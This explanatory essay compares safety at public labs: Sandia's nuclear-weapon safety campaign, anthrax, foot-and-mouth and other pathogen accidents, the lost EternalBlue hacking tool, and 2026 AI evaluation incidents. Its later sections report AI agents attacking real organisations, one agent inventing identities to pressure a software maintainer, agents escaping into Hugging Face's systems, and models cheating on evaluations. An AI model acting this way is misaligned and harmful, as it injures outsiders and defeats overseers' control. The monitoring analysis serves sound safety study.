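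The usual safety requirement at the time limited the chance of accidental detonation to one in a million. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, recalls that the requirement did not specify whether this limit was per weapon, per year or for the whole stockpile. If the limit was per weapon, 10,000 weapons would carry a combined risk of about one in 100. Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's liaison committee with the Atomic Energy Commission, thought no politician could accept that risk. He had begun discussing a new standard with Sandia's engineers in 1967, before the Thule crash.

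Walske issued the new standard on 14 March 1968. In normal storage and use, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. In an accident, it must not exceed one in a million for each weapon exposed. For 10,000 weapons that meet the standard, the combined lifetime risk from normal storage and use is at most about one in 100,000. Walske predicted in his letter that the standard would not increase development time or cost.

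The accident record could not show whether a weapon met this standard. In *Command and Control* (2013), the journalist Eric Schlosser cites a Sandia study that found at least 1,200 weapons had been in significant incidents between 1950 and March 1968. None had caused a nuclear explosion. But even if every incident had carried the same risk of an explosion, that record would show, with 95% confidence, only that the risk was below about one in 400. The standard was 2,500 times stricter, so the laboratories had to test how the parts failed.

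### Sandia's safety department

In July 1968 Sandia put Stevens in charge of a new nuclear safety department. He recalls asking for about six technical staff and two years of funding. If they had not found a fundamentally safer approach by then, Sandia could close the department.

One of the group's engineers, Stan Spray, had weapon parts burned and crushed to see how they failed. According to Schlosser, charred circuit boards, which normally insulate, could carry current, and melted solder could reconnect a circuit it was supposed to break. Designers had assumed that unconnected circuits would stay separate in an accident.

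A related project tried to design a bomb that would not scatter plutonium in any plausible accident. The bomb would have been several inches wider and heavier, so the Air Force was unlikely to want it, but one of its switches became an early model for the 1972 design. A company with a single product to sell might have counted the project as a failure, but the Atomic Energy Commission, which sponsored Sandia, could fund it anyway and use the switch.

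The strong-link design entered the stockpile in 1977 in the B61-5 bomb, and strong links have stayed in use. By October 2013, a government plant had built 1,000 of them for one type of submarine warhead, according to Sandia Lab News (2013).

### Robert Peurifoy's campaign

Robert Peurifoy, who spent 39 years at Sandia according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2019), became its director of weapon development in September 1973. He required the new design in all new weapons. Schlosser writes that Peurifoy refused to sign the release for any weapon that lacked it, and weapons could not enter the stockpile without his signature.

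He had no such power over weapons that the armed forces already held. In February 1974, his department proposed to Sandia's senior managers that the older bombs be retrofitted with the new design. Stevens recalls that their reactions ranged from indifference to direct opposition, so the retrofit's first opponents were inside the public lab. Two vice presidents objected that the proposal would imply Sandia had made mistakes, and that it would divert money from research to weapons that would eventually be replaced.

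In November 1974 Peurifoy's superior, Glenn Fowler, sent the proposal to the Atomic Energy Commission. In his letter, Fowler recommended retiring or modifying seven types of weapon and replacing four others between 1975 and 1985. He also recommended that, until then, bombers carry the older weapons on alert only where national security absolutely required it. The main response was a series of studies. Sandia's staff then showed burned circuit boards to anyone who would come, and by 1990 they had briefed about 5,000 people, many from outside the laboratory.

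Sandia's engineers drew up a schedule for the whole stockpile in 1977. The Pentagon endorsed the aim in March 1979 but accepted only two of the proposed modification programmes. It asked for more studies of ten weapon systems and wanted to exclude 17 others. Work on the two programmes was not allowed to delay new weapons. Modifications began in 1984, 12 years after Sandia worked out the design.

By the late 1980s, Peurifoy's main concern was the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried on alert. In 1989 Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, signed a letter about it to the Department of Energy, but he softened the wording and sent it to a less senior official than the draft had named. Nobody replied. Senator John Glenn then happened to visit Sandia that April, heard Peurifoy's briefing and offered to raise the matter with the energy secretary, James Watkins, who had not known about it.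 The Washington Post reported on the missile in May 1990, and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took it off alert bombers the next month.

Stevens was one of the campaigners, so this account may be biased in their favor. But the independent Drell panel also concluded that officials had known about serious problems for at least a decade and had not dealt with them.

### The military's objections

Cost was one reason for the delay. Schlosser reports that Peurifoy put the cost of modification at about $100,000 per weapon, and that the government estimated it would cost $360 million to modify the Air Force's two most common bombs. The Pentagon's nuclear agency warned that the work would leave less money for new weapons.

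The armed forces also thought their weapons were safe enough. *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, the Livermore physicist Kidder's response to a congressman's questions of July 1990, called their nuclear safety record over 45 years perfect. The Air Force had stopped flying bombers on constant airborne alert in 1968, and the Drell panel found that no accident since then had scattered plutonium. This change in procedure probably prevented more accidents in the 1970s than any new switch did.

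But a good safety record was weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters, and some of that record was due to luck. In September 1980, a bomber loaded with nuclear weapons caught fire on the ground at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons.

Making nuclear weapons safer sometimes reduced their performance. Ordinary weapons explosive can detonate if it hits something at about 100 miles an hour. An "insensitive" explosive, which entered the stockpile in 1979, needs an impact of at least 1,200 miles an hour, but it has only about two thirds as much energy per pound. In 1983 officials chose the ordinary explosive for the W88 warhead for Trident submarine missiles. The Drell panel calculated that using the insensitive explosive would have meant about 10% less range for each missile, seven warheads instead of eight, or somewhat less powerful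 warheads.

Officials had reasoned that submarines were so isolated that the safety advantage would be very small. The panel was less sure, because crews loaded the missiles with the warheads already attached, close to rocket fuel that could detonate. It did not conclude that the choice was wrong, but it asked for a review of what a redesign would cost. The armed forces could learn from safety research what they were giving up, but not how much range a safer missile was worth.

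### What the Drell panel found

The House Armed Services Committee set up the panel in June 1990 and published its report in December. The panel's other two members were John Foster, a former director of Livermore, and the Nobel laureate Charles Townes. The panel found that 52% of the stockpile had Sandia's electrical safety design and 25% had the insensitive explosive. It reported that new three-dimensional computer models showed a higher risk of accidental nuclear detonation for some warheads than earlier two-dimensional models had.

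The Drell panel blamed the organisation of safety reviews for part of the delay. The service that used a weapon always chaired the groups that reviewed it, and most of the groups' members were usually that service's officers or civilian employees. An officer who objected to a missile could damage his career. At the Department of Energy, the post responsible for nuclear weapons had gone without a permanent holder for more than three years.

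The panel wanted independent teams to challenge each design, and it wanted the three laboratory directors to be able to take exceptional safety concerns directly to the secretaries of defence and energy. It also wanted the developers of a weapon to have to show that it was safe, instead of leaving critics to show that it was dangerous.

Cheney made the SRAM-A's removal from alert permanent the same month. The end of the Cold War then led the United States to retire many of its older weapons. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, written in the 1990s by the Los Alamos Study Group, a watchdog group, credits retirements with resolving many of the panel's concerns. It is therefore hard to tell how many weapons the armed forces would have modified if they had kept them all. The refurbished W88, which entered production in 2021, still uses conventional explosive.

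### Accidents at the laboratories and plants

The laboratories were less careful with some of their own work. In 1945 and 1946, two Los Alamos physicists, Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, died after separate experiments with the same plutonium core. In each case a slip of the hand caused a criticality accident, an unintended chain reaction that gives off intense radiation without a nuclear explosion. Los Alamos then began running such experiments by remote control. In 1958 another worker there, Cecil Kelley, died after plutonium collected in a mixing tank and started a chain reaction.

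The worst contamination came from Rocky Flats, a production plant near Denver, rather than from a research laboratory. The plant made the plutonium cores for American weapons. Dow Chemical ran it for the government until 1975, when Rockwell took over. It had serious fires in 1957 and 1969, and drums stored outdoors leaked oil containing plutonium into the soil. FBI agents raided the plant in 1989, and in 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid an $18.5 million fine. The clean-up ended in 2005 and cost about $7 billion.

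Rocky Flats is good evidence of how the laboratories' sponsor handled safety, but it reveals little about the quality of their research. The Department of Energy paid for safer weapons while it let contractors run a dangerous plant. The department was also largely responsible for inspecting its own sites until 1988, when Congress created the independent Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to advise the energy secretary. Stevens names Rocky Flats as a particular reason for the board's creation.

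Criticality safety rules at Los Alamos's plutonium facility limit how much plutonium workers can put in one place. *A Year After Pausing Plutonium Operations, Two-Thirds of Los Alamos PF-4* reports 15 violations of these rules in the first half of 2013, almost as many as in all of 2011. After the board's staff found wrongly stored material in one room, work there stopped, and the laboratory's director, Charles McMillan, extended the pause to the whole facility on 27 June.

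In a letter the next month, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2013) called some of the weaknesses long-standing and blamed flaws in federal oversight and the contractor's own checks. The National Nuclear Security Administration (2014), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the weapons, reported that some processes had still not restarted in September 2014. The pause shows the director was willing to stop important work for more than a year. But the outside inspectors had no weapons programme to deliver, which probably made it easier for them to insist on the rules.

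### How far the comparison with AI holds

Sandia's record is good evidence that a public lab can do useful safety research its customer has not asked for. A small team produced very valuable results, but the share that reached users (u in the formula from the first section) stayed low for years. Part of that delay came from conditions that don't apply to AI.

The weapons laboratories had one buyer, so when the Pentagon refused to modify a bomb, Sandia could not offer the method to anyone else. A public AI lab can take a new safeguard to several developers, and if one adopts it, customers can ask the others why they have not. But a single buyer can make a change everywhere at once, as Cheney did when he took the SRAM-A off alert. No official can currently order every AI developer in the world to adopt a safeguard.

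AI models also change faster than weapons. Developers release new ones every few months, so a public lab does not have to wait a decade for the next design. A company that runs a model on its own servers can update it for all users at once, whereas thousands of bombs have to be modified one by one. But the faster pace is a disadvantage for slow research. Sandia completed its design four years after the new standard, when the weapons it had studied were still in service. An AI safety method that takes four years to develop may not work on the models in use by then.

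Physical custody made Sandia's research easier. Its engineers knew the full designs and could burn or crush real parts, whereas AISI has not reported access to the parameters of leading closed models. The government also knew how many weapons it had and could withdraw them. No one can count or withdraw all the downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so a safety lab would need to find the model's flaws before release.

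The laboratories had no commercial rivals, but their customer, the military, was competing with the Soviet Union. Officers worried that safety devices would make weapons slower to use or less effective, much as AI companies worry that longer testing will let a competitor get ahead. A company may feel this pressure more strongly, because its customers can switch to a less cautious developer within days. But pressure from customers and courts may also give it more reason to accept a public lab's advice than the Air Force had.

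Peurifoy's signature may be the most useful example for a new public lab, because it let him keep unsafe new weapons out of the stockpile. He had to persuade others to deal with the old ones, which he and his allies spent 16 years trying to do. AISI often tests models before release but can't stop them from being released. If a law gave a public lab that power, companies would have a strong reason to use its research. But the lab would also share the blame for any model it approved, which could make it too cautious or draw its researchers into routine checks.

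## Accidents and misuse at public labs: pathogens, cyber tools and AI agents

A public lab that tests dangerous AI models has to run them, often with their safeguards switched off. Governments have long run labs that handle other dangerous things, and public ownership alone has not made them safe. Public labs have leaked anthrax, lost a powerful hacking tool and, in July 2026, run a test in which AI agents targeted strangers on the internet. The public learned of some of these events within days and of one after 13 years. The delay depended mostly on whether the government had something to hide and whether outsiders could find out without its help.

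### Sverdlovsk, 1979

On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that a worker had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust pipe and the next shift had started the machinery without it. Alibek was not there and heard this from colleagues.

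The Soviet Union had joined a treaty banning biological weapons, so it could not admit what the laboratory was making. Officials blamed infected meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. Two pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, secretly kept tissue samples and notes from the autopsies. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible. Matthew Meselson and colleagues (1994) then worked out where the victims had been on the day of the release. Most had been in a narrow strip up to four kilometres downwind of the laboratory, a pattern that infected meat could not explain.

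Some victims fell ill as late as six weeks after the release, so an honest warning in the first days could have given more of them time to take antibiotics. A private company might also have lied about the cause, but it could not have sent the secret police to collect the medical records. The Soviet Union continued the programme after the accident and, according to Alibek, moved its anthrax production to a plant in Kazakhstan.

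### The anthrax letters of 2001

In autumn 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI first pursued the scientist Steven Hatfill, who later received a $5.8 million settlement. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, had sent the letters alone. Ivins, who had helped the FBI examine the letters, killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors had charged him. The government closed the case in 2010.

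The scientific evidence led to a flask of spores that Ivins looked after. The spores in the letters included four unusual genetic variants. The FBI found all four in only eight of more than 1,000 samples collected from laboratories, and it traced all eight to the flask. A National Academies committee reported in 2011 that the genetic evidence was consistent with the FBI's conclusion, but that the science alone could not establish the source of the spores. The committee did not judge the other evidence against Ivins, such as his unexplained late nights in the laboratory.

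If the FBI was right, the attacker's job at a public lab was to defend the country against anthrax. The FBI took nearly seven years to name him, but by 2002 Congress had passed a law that made laboratories register their stocks of the most dangerous pathogens and tightened the vetting of people who handle them. The Army institute's records were still incomplete in 2009, when it stopped most of its research to count its stocks and found more than 9,000 vials that its database did not list. Spending on biodefence also grew rapidly after the attack, which gave more people in more laboratories access to the same pathogens.

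### A leaking drain at Pirbright

In 2007, two laboratories at the Pirbright site in southern England worked with foot-and-mouth virus. The government-funded Institute for Animal Health studied the disease, and the private company Merial made vaccine against it. On 3 August, officials confirmed the disease in cattle on a nearby farm. The next day they announced that the strain was one both laboratories used, which implicated the site. The institute's own staff had identified the strain, because the institute was also the national reference laboratory for the disease.

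Within about five weeks, two investigations concluded that live virus had probably leaked from old drains into the soil and that lorries from building work had carried contaminated mud off the site. Merial was the more likely source because it had been growing the virus in far larger volumes than the institute, but the investigators could not prove which laboratory the virus had come from.

The institute owned the drains and Merial used them, and both had known for years that the drains needed work. Brian Spratt's review for the government found that the institute, Merial and the farming department had discussed repairs at length, but nobody had provided the money. The disease reached eight premises and cost the government and the livestock industry roughly £150 million.

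The farming department licensed and inspected the site and was also a major customer. After a further review, inspection passed to the Health and Safety Executive, which had no stake in the research. A federated AI network could easily have an equivalent of the drain, such as a shared computing system that one member owns, several use, and no one has the budget to secure.

### Three American lapses in 2014

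In June 2014 a laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, sent anthrax samples to colleagues who were not equipped to handle live anthrax. Its staff thought they had killed the bacteria, but had not checked properly. The CDC discovered the mistake on 13 June and announced it six days later. Dozens of employees might have breathed in spores, but none fell ill.

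On 1 July government scientists clearing out a cold room near Washington found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s. Two still contained live virus. An international agreement allows only two laboratories to keep smallpox, one in the United States and one in Russia, and the cold room was not in either. The CDC announced the find a week later.

The influenza case took the longest to become public. A CDC laboratory had contaminated a mild bird flu sample with the deadly H5N1 strain and sent it to the Department of Agriculture, whose scientists noticed when their chickens died. The scientists told the CDC laboratory in May, but the CDC's leaders did not hear of it until 9 July and told the public two days later. The delay occurred because the information stayed with the people who made the mistake, not because of a policy of concealing it from the public.

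The CDC temporarily closed the influenza and anthrax laboratories and stopped shipments from its high-security laboratories while it reviewed their procedures. In October the White House paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza and two other viruses more dangerous. These measures did not address a similar problem at the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, which had been sending out live anthrax labelled as dead for more than a decade. A private company in Maryland discovered the error in May 2015 by testing its sample, and the Pentagon eventually found that nearly 200 laboratories had received live anthrax.

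### EternalBlue

The NSA breaks into foreign computers and helps protect American ones. When it finds a flaw in common software, these two jobs conflict. If it tells the manufacturer, everyone's computers become safer, including those of its targets. If it keeps quiet, it can use the flaw to spy, but anyone else who finds it can use it too.

The NSA's hacking tool EternalBlue exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the agency kept secret for more than five years, former employees told The Washington Post. The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that somebody had taken the tool. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April, and in May attackers used it in WannaCry, a program that locked files and demanded a ransom. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and Britain's National Audit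 Office estimated that it forced the National Health Service to cancel over 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack. In June Russian military hackers used the same tool in NotPetya, which did $10 billion of damage worldwide by the White House's estimate.

Computers with the March update were protected against EternalBlue itself, so the NSA's late warning prevented some of the harm. An earlier warning would have given hospitals years to install the update instead of two months. The NSA has not published an account of how it lost the tool. However, the White House published the rules agencies use to decide whether to disclose a flaw in November 2017, and the NSA openly reported a serious Windows flaw to Microsoft in 2020.

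Private companies also suffer such losses. In 2015 an intruder published the internal files of Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spying software to governments, and within days criminals were using software flaws the company had kept secret. The NSA differed in having the power to decide, on behalf of everyone who used Windows, that the risk was worth taking. A public AI lab would face the same choice if its sponsor wanted to use the attacks its researchers discovered.

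### AISI's 122 test runs

In late July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks by having AI agents try to break into them. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, although it says some of the actions had limited effects.

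Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs. The 21% probably overstates how often Mythos 5 would take such actions if each run started afresh, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, to match what a human attacker would have, and no agent broke out of the test environment. AISI had also switched off the companies' filters against hacking. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task look impossible to complete within its limits, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they could have completed it as intended. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because AISI had assumed that their training made this unnecessary.

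AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. Later that day they cut off everyone's access to the models under test and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, as Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reported. AISI published its account and a 35-page technical report on 4 August.

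AISI responded quickly to an accident it had some reason to expect. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The same day, AISI published a finding that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. On 23 July, Anthropic began checking its old tests and stopped its cyber evaluations within the day. AISI's agents first went outside the bounds of their tests on 25 July. AISI admits that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

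AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, says that most testing could resume. AISI had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and changed how it designs tests. The pause lasted about nine weeks, a significant loss for a lab whose tests are most useful before a model's release.

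### OpenAI and Anthropic in the same summer

The attack on Hugging Face did more damage than anything AISI has reported. OpenAI's escaped agents entered the site's internal systems between 11 and 13 July and copied credentials and private code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that an AI agent system had broken in, but the company did not know whose it was. OpenAI identified its own models as the source four days later and said so publicly on 21 July.

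OpenAI concedes that some signals could have triggered an earlier response. According to its technical report, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June and responders traced the activity to the cyber evaluation, but the staff on call advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal server, and it shut the server down. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the intrusion into Hugging Face. AISI, by contrast, stopped every run after one alert.

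Anthropic's agents reached the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had built some of the tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), models gained access to the systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 runs and obtained several hundred rows of data from one organisation. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time of the announcement had not noticed anything. The public might never have heard of these incidents if Anthropic had not searched for them.

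| Lab | Intrusion or attempt | Lab found it | Lab told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | From 25 July | 28 July | 4 August |
| OpenAI | 11–13 July | 19 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | After 31 August |

AISI and OpenAI both disclosed the behaviour in the table ten days after it began. AISI found its problem sooner than OpenAI did but then took longer to announce it. OpenAI had less choice about timing, since Hugging Face had already reported the break-in to the police and the public. Anthropic took months to find its incidents but only six days to announce the first three.

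Anthropic published its July account quickly, which made it less accurate. The account described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. After a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed and concluded that the models had misread evidence in ways that suited their task. It was most worried about Mythos 5, the model that had caused most of the trouble at AISI.

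All three labs turned to METR for an outside review. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, after three outside researchers had spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI did not pay for it. But Redwood Research notes that the review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes, so the researchers could not judge why the June alert had failed to stop the test. Anthropic later agreed to an eight-week review in which its employees may share confidential information. AISI said in August that it was still settling the scope of its review with METR. A public lab should find it easier than a company to accept a broad review because it has no product to protect, but its sponsor may want to avoid embarrassment.

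In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the common failure was a lack of monitoring. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, called AISI's experiment reasonable practice but thought it should have had purpose-built monitoring from the start. Both AISI and the companies ran tests that had become too dangerous for their precautions, so public or private ownership made little difference in this respect.

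The companies had more resources to fix the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in a programme that began in April. That is more than AISI's whole technical staff. By 31 August Anthropic had resumed its internal and external cyber evaluations, a month before AISI resumed most of its own.

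Anthropic could also investigate causes that AISI could not. It examined the models' internal activity and training records but found no single cause. In a separate experiment, it trained a model on 80 tasks that the model could cheat on. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. When Anthropic recreated parts of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

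AISI's follow-up research concentrated on behaviour. In September it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on shared software more often than earlier OpenAI models had. AISI has more reason than OpenAI to look for that result, and more reason than Anthropic to publish it. The accident led to useful research on both sides, and AISI's research applied to more than one company's models.

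### Why nobody can say which labs are safer

The incident rates from summer 2026 for AISI and Anthropic are not comparable, because they cover different kinds of runs. Agents misbehaved in one of every 12 runs at AISI and one of every 23,500 at Anthropic. AISI counted the runs from one exercise, in which every agent had internet access. Anthropic counted all the runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, including many tests that gave the model little reason to try. Anthropic's total also left out the runs that contained the fourth incident.

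Even a fair comparison would need a lot of data. If one lab had one incident per 23,500 runs, another would need about 70,000 similar runs without an incident to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was lower. Exercises of 122 runs, like AISI's, are far too small to show this.

Biology has had the same difficulty for longer. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office reported that no federal agency knew how many high-containment laboratories the United States had. Registered laboratories must report accidents, however, and Richard Henkel and colleagues (2012) counted 727 reports of the theft, loss or release of the most dangerous pathogens between 2004 and 2010, with 11 infections among laboratory workers. About 10,000 people were authorized to handle these pathogens, so there was roughly one reported infection for every 6,400 person-years of authorized access. This rate is a poor measure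 of risk because some of those people worked with live pathogens daily and others hardly ever did.

Published reviews of laboratory infections usually sort them by pathogen, cause or country, so they are little help in comparing public and private labs. Individual cases can't settle the comparison either, since private sites have also had serious accidents. In 2009 the deaths of ferrets in a Czech laboratory led to the discovery that a flu sample from the company Baxter contained live H5N1. In 2014 a GlaxoSmithKline plant in Belgium accidentally released 45 litres of concentrated live polio virus into the waste water.

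Secrecy distorts the accident records of both public and private labs, because governments can classify accidents and companies can settle with victims confidentially. Outsiders are more likely to hear about an accident that makes nearby people or animals ill, as at Pirbright, than about a stolen file. A lab that searches its records thoroughly and publishes what it finds will also look worse than one that never searches.

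Public labs would probably have more serious accidents than private labs even if they were equally careful, because governments give them the most dangerous work. Only government laboratories are allowed to keep smallpox. AISI's job is to find out the worst that models can do without their usual filters. A fair comparison would be between a public lab and a company team running the same test on the same model.

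Better comparisons of public and private organisations exist outside research. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), by David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro, compares how public and private power plants, hospitals and water suppliers in the United States obeyed environmental laws. The public ones broke the rules more often, and regulators were less likely to penalise them. Because the study covers many organisations under the same rules, it gives some reason to doubt that public owners are naturally more careful, although pollution from a hospital boiler is very different from an AI experiment. The findings also fit what happened at Pirbright, where a government department inspected a site it depended on.

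A network of AI labs could start collecting the missing figures cheaply. Members could count test runs using the same categories, such as whether the agent had internet access and whether its safeguards were on, and report every case in which it acted outside its permitted limits. American aviation offers a precedent for reporting near misses. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which cannot punish them, instead of to the regulator that licenses them. An AI version would also need to accept reports from company staff, or it would again count accidents at only one type of lab.
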